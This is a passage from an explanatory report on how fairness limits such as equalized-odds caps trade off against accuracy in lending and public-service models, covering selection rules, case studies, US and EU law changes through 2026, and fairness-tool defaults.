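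On the credit card data, the fairer pipelines caught 26% of defaulters instead of 37%. Part of the improvement in EOD may therefore have come from predicting default less often for everyone, which brings all the groups' rates closer to zero.

### Setting the limit before or after the search

Weerts and colleagues say researchers have used both constraints and multi-objective search without much discussion of which is better. They argue that a constraint simplifies both the search and the final choice, since the lender takes the best model that meets the limit. The result is also easier to explain. Cotter and colleagues add that a limit keeps its meaning when someone adds another requirement. An EOD of at most 0.05 means the same with or without a limit on demographic parity, whereas adding a term to a weighted sum changes how much every other term counts.

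Weerts and colleagues, however, argue that a constraint changes the goal to finding the best model within the limit, and so excludes models with a better trade-off. A front would show such models, including ones like C in the five-model pool that narrowly miss the limit. The front also remains useful if the limit changes, while a constrained search may have to restart or at least continue from its recorded trials.

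The two sides also disagree about where limits come from. Perrone and colleagues say that laws often set an acceptable range, and cite the 80% rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Weerts and colleagues reply that this rule covers only a narrow part of US labour law, and that EU anti-discrimination law depends on context and interpretation. They warn against treating a limit on a fairness measure as a legal standard. That is a strong objection to calling τ = 0.05 a legal requirement, but a lender can still adopt it as its own policy.

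A trade-off front leaves the user with the hardest decision, which is how to balance accuracy against fairness. In *FairPilot*, Di Carlo, Nezami and colleagues (2023) built a tool that trains models over a grid of hyperparameters and displays the fronts interactively. They argue that ordinary users cannot be expected to write a formula combining accuracy with the many definitions of fairness. But a front rules out fewer models as the number of measures grows. Among 100 models with unrelated scores, about 5 are on the front with two measures, 14 with three and 28 with four. Because of sampling error in the validation data, a model may also be on the front only by chance.

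Seeing the trade-off curve before setting a limit can also weaken a lender's commitment to fairness, because the lender may choose whatever limit allows the model it already prefers. Fixing τ in advance prevents this, provided the lender does not change it afterwards.

### When each rule suits

A threshold suits a lender that has already committed to a limit, particularly a tight one, because the search can then concentrate on models that meet it. According to Karl and colleagues, a requirement can be a constraint if improvement beyond the set value isn't needed. If reducing the gap further is always valuable, fairness belongs in the objective.

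A weighted sum makes sense when the lender can put a price on both performance and fairness, because the weight can then reflect those prices. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an organization willing to pay a set amount for each false positive it avoids in a disadvantaged group. Without such prices, the effect of a default like α = 0.5 depends on the scales of the measures. In the fraud study, this default lowered recall far more than FB-auto's weight did.

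The shortlist rule suits a developer who can give up only a fixed amount of accuracy and wants the most fairness in return. It needs a sensible measure of performance. In the bank marketing data used by Simões and Correia, 88.3% of clients did not open a deposit, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 88.3% accurate and has an EOD of 0. A 95% rule would shortlist and select that useless model unless the best model's accuracy exceeded 93%. Ranking avoids choosing a weight, but it cannot guarantee that the selected model meets a limit.

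Searching for the front is most useful early in a project, while the people responsible are still discussing what to require. Weerts and colleagues suggest adding a constraint to limit the search to the relevant part of the front. A lender that would never accept an EOD above 0.15 could search only below that value, agree on a limit after seeing how much predictive performance each option sacrifices, and check the selected model on fresh data.

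## Evidence from lending, public services and software tools

Much less is known about how a fairness limit affects accuracy outside benchmarks. Researchers have mostly simulated decisions using old records or asked practitioners what they do. None of the studies below deployed the same system under a tight limit and then a loose one, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the experiments above. These studies are more informative about which measures organizations use and who sets the limits.

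### Choosing a fixed number of people to help

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied programs that can serve only some of the people who need them. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect first. El Salvador's Ministry of Education wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. A fourth case used public DonorsChoose data to pick 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded.

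The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected who really were at risk. They measured fairness by comparing recall (the true positive rate) across groups, so their target was equal opportunity, not equalized odds. They trained a large grid of models and gave each group its own cut-off, as follows:

1. Rank the people in each group by score, using a past cohort whose outcomes are known.
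2. For each person, calculate the share of the group's at-risk members found by that point in the ranking.
3. Merge the groups in order of that share and fill the available places from the top.
4. Count the places that went to each group, and select the same numbers from a later cohort.

Before this adjustment, the disparities ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in Johnson County to a 250% disparity in El Salvador between students who were old for their grade and other students. The adjustment substantially reduced these disparities and changed precision on later cohorts by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but their small size is better evidence that little precision was lost, since a small study can miss a real loss.

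In Johnson County, every unadjusted model in the researchers' first test had a significant disparity, so choosing among those models would not have been enough to avoid one. Choosing the model before or after adjusting the cut-offs made no practical difference, which fits Cruz and Hardt's advice to find the most accurate model first.

A fixed number of places may help explain the small loss. Suppose an agency has 500 places and gives 400 to group A, which has 800 people in need, and 100 to group B, which has 400. Half of those selected in each group are in need, so recall is 25% in A and 12.5% in B. Near the cut-offs, 45% of the people in A and 40% of those in B are in need. If the agency moves 80 places from A to B, it reaches 36 fewer people in need in A and 32 more in B. Recall becomes 20.5% in both groups, while precision falls only from 50% to 49.2%.

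The loss is small because people in need are common on both sides of each cut-off, so the adjustment replaces most of those it drops from one group with people in need from the other. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that programs with more places could face a larger trade-off, because people in need are sparser further down the ranking and the cut-offs have to move further. They did not test this explanation directly. When they varied the number of places in Johnson County, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every number they tried.

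Short lists also keep differences in recall small, as low rejection rates did in the bank-account fraud study. In the example, A's recall starts at twice B's, but the gap is only 0.125, which would meet the ACE experiment's hard limit of 0.25.

### Less discriminatory models in lending

US lenders have dealt with a similar problem under disparate impact doctrine, which can make a policy illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. A lender can defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. For a credit model, this means looking for another that performs about as well with a smaller disparity.

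This reverses the selection problem in the first section, because the limit is on performance and the search minimizes the gap. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, write it as

minimize gap(f) over all models f, subject to

- FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε₁
- FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε₂

where f₀ is the lender's current model and ε₁ and ε₂ are the increases in error that the lender will tolerate. They limit both error rates because a lender's profit depends on each of them. A limit on accuracy alone would let the new model refuse fewer good applicants and approve more who default, which could lose money. In their experiments, the gap was the difference between groups in false negative rates, which equals the gap in true positive rates.

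Exhaustive search software solved the problem for linear classifiers. In 14 of 18 audits, it proved that on the audit data, no linear model within the limits had a smaller gap. Ordinary tuning cannot prove this.

The audits covered three datasets, two kinds of current model and three lending conditions, including a stricter approval policy. The table shows the results for logistic regression under standard conditions. The groups are men and women, except in the FICO data, where they are people with and without a thin credit file. Having a thin file is not a legally protected characteristic.

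| Dataset | Gap on audit data | Gap on test data | False positive rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Adult | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The new model had a smaller gap than the current model on the test data in 15 of the 18 audits, but the limits on performance mostly did not hold. In 16 audits, at least one of the new model's overall error rates was higher than the current model's on the test data. The increases were at most 1.1 percentage points on Adult, but on German Credit the new model in the table approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% before. The German Credit audit set had only 200 people, described by 56 features, so the search could fit them almost perfectly. These results show that fairer models can exist, but mostly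 do not show that a lender could adopt them without increasing its error rates.

### What lenders do

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about such searches. Most described a basic method called drop-one analysis, in which a lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

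Several interviewees were comfortable with hyperparameter tuning because it uses group data only to compare finished models. Many lenders keep race and sex data away from the people who build models, since using it in a lending decision could be illegal. One bank let its developers check for bias during development but capped the number of checks, fearing that 150 checks could indirectly reveal group membership. Such a cap would limit the number of trials in constrained tuning, because each trial requires measuring the fairness gap.

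Lenders also measured disparity in different ways. Many compared approval rates or average scores, but one compared each group's predicted defaults with its past defaults and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the historical difference between groups. Most lenders outside the mortgage market do not record race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error to any measured gap.

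The acceptable loss of performance was nearly always ad hoc. Some lenders accepted none. One consultant described developers who rejected models with a KS statistic of 0.48 or 0.49 because the current model scored 0.50. The KS statistic is the largest difference between a model's true and false positive rates at any cut-off. The consultant asked why lenders would let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

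The interviews do not show how common each practice is. Black and colleagues did not speak to small lenders or state regulators, and people may describe their own employer's work too favourably.

### A dispute over accuracy at Upstart

Upstart, an online lending platform, faced an impasse over how much performance to give up. It had agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2022) describes a search for alternative models that begins when a protected group's approval rate is less than 90% of the comparison group's and the difference is statistically significant. Black applicants' approval rate fell below that level. The monitors then tried different combinations of inputs, tuned the hyperparameters, and found an alternative that would probably have been workable, but Upstart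 had already updated its model.

The monitors proposed accepting a fairer model if its average error was within one standard error of the current model's. One standard error was 10 points on Upstart's confidential error measure. Upstart's own test compares a new model with the current one on the same subsets of loans, which cancels much of the sampling error, so the monitors' range overstates the uncertainty about which model is better. The range would also be wider for a lender with less data, which would then have to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

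A measurable difference in performance may not matter in practice. In one comparison, the fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans, and it did better on two of five subsets of the later loans. The test was not fully independent, because the monitors had used data from the later period to decide which inputs to remove.

The dispute was still unresolved when the monitoring ended. Relman Colfax (2024) warned in its final report that lenders may rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it has to match the current model's measured performance exactly. Upstart said the proposed alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably and offered an alternative of its own, but the monitors did not validate Upstart's claims about that model.

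Lenders also need to know when they can stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it. If a model costs $100 to train and the lender values each percentage point of disparity removed at $5,000, it should stop when it expects the next model to remove less than 0.02 points. On public credit and housing data, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and much sooner in several cases. The method applies to repeated random draws from one training procedure, so a different kind of model or new data could still do better.

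### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known numerical guideline in US discrimination law is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule of thumb, the 80% rule on selection rates that Perrone and colleagues cited. Upstart's 90% trigger is a stricter version.

Both tests compare selection rates, so neither limits EOD. The lender in the first section approved 100 of 150 people in one group and 90 of 150 in the other, a ratio of exactly 0.90, so it would pass both tests even though its EOD is 0.15. A perfect classifier has an EOD of 0, but it would fail both tests if 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, because its approval ratio would be 0.75.

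Selection rates are also easier for lenders to measure than EOD, which requires knowing whether each applicant would have repaid. Lenders never find this out for the applicants they refuse, so an EOD measured only on approved borrowers may be quite different from the true EOD among all applicants.

### Legal limits as of December 2026

US lending law sets no numerical limit on EOD. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that regulators had given no exact method for testing disparities, and some wanted the regulator to name an acceptable loss of performance. The wording of the standard for less discriminatory alternatives varies. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the US housing department rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective", while guidance on credit has at different times used "equally effective" and "approximately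 equally effective".

A single numerical threshold would make decisions more consistent, but it might not suit every lender. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a purely quantitative definition cannot work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact liability. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop using it as far as the law permits. Three banking regulators then notified the institutions they supervise of changes to their fair lending expectations, according to Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*. The law firm Steptoe reports that one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also removed references to disparate impact from its fair lending handbook.

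The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its final rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule removes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, which the consumer-law group NCLC traces to 1977.

The rule does not affect disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026), so mortgage lenders in particular still have reason to look for alternatives. The rule may not settle the question for other loans either, because it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read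 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact.

Lenders will probably still search less. Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did, and one said their bank would not review its models at all without the legal risk.

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but it sets no numerical limit on EOD. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirement to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). For now, organizations on both sides of the Atlantic that want a limit on EOD must set their own.

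### Limits in software tools

If developers do not choose a limit, their software may apply a default. Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method has a default bound of 0.01, which allows a gap of up to about 0.02 between two groups. AIF360's reject option method, which changes decisions close to the cut-off, has a default target range of −0.05 to 0.05 for the demographic parity difference.

These defaults are tighter than the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.325 in the ACE experiment. They also do not adjust for group size, so sampling error can make even a perfectly equal model fail them when a group is small.

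In *FairAgent* (October 2025), the user states the fairness limit, and the system automates other steps as well as the tuning described earlier. A language model examines the uploaded data, suggests which attributes need protection and prepares the data for training. The user can override its suggestions. The system also trains an ordinary model for comparison.

The developers tested it on Adult and on law school data with a limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01. They tried two mitigation methods, each with five language models. The table shows the range across the language models when the limit was on equalized odds.

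| Mitigation method | Dataset | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adult | 84.0% to 84.8% | 0.045 to 0.058 |
| Adversarial training | Law school | 89.5% to 90.6% | 0.041 to 0.053 |
| Constrained learning | Adult | 85.0% to 85.1% | 0.047 to 0.055 |
| Constrained learning | Law school | 89.7% to 90.1% | 0.051 to 0.055 |

The choice of language model had little effect here but a large effect in one test with a limit on demographic parity. In that test, which used adversarial training on the law school data, accuracy was 72.5% with Gemini 2.0 and about 90% with each of the other four models.

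The reported results omit the accuracy of the ordinary models, so they do not show how much the limit reduced accuracy. The developers also varied the limit from 0.02 to 0.09, but reported only how close the gaps came to it, typically within about 0.005.

All 20 equalized odds results were within the tolerance, but 14 were above 0.05 and would fail a strict check at that limit. The largest overshoot was 0.008, so a lender with a firm limit of 0.05 could ask for 0.04 instead, but would still need some margin for sampling error.
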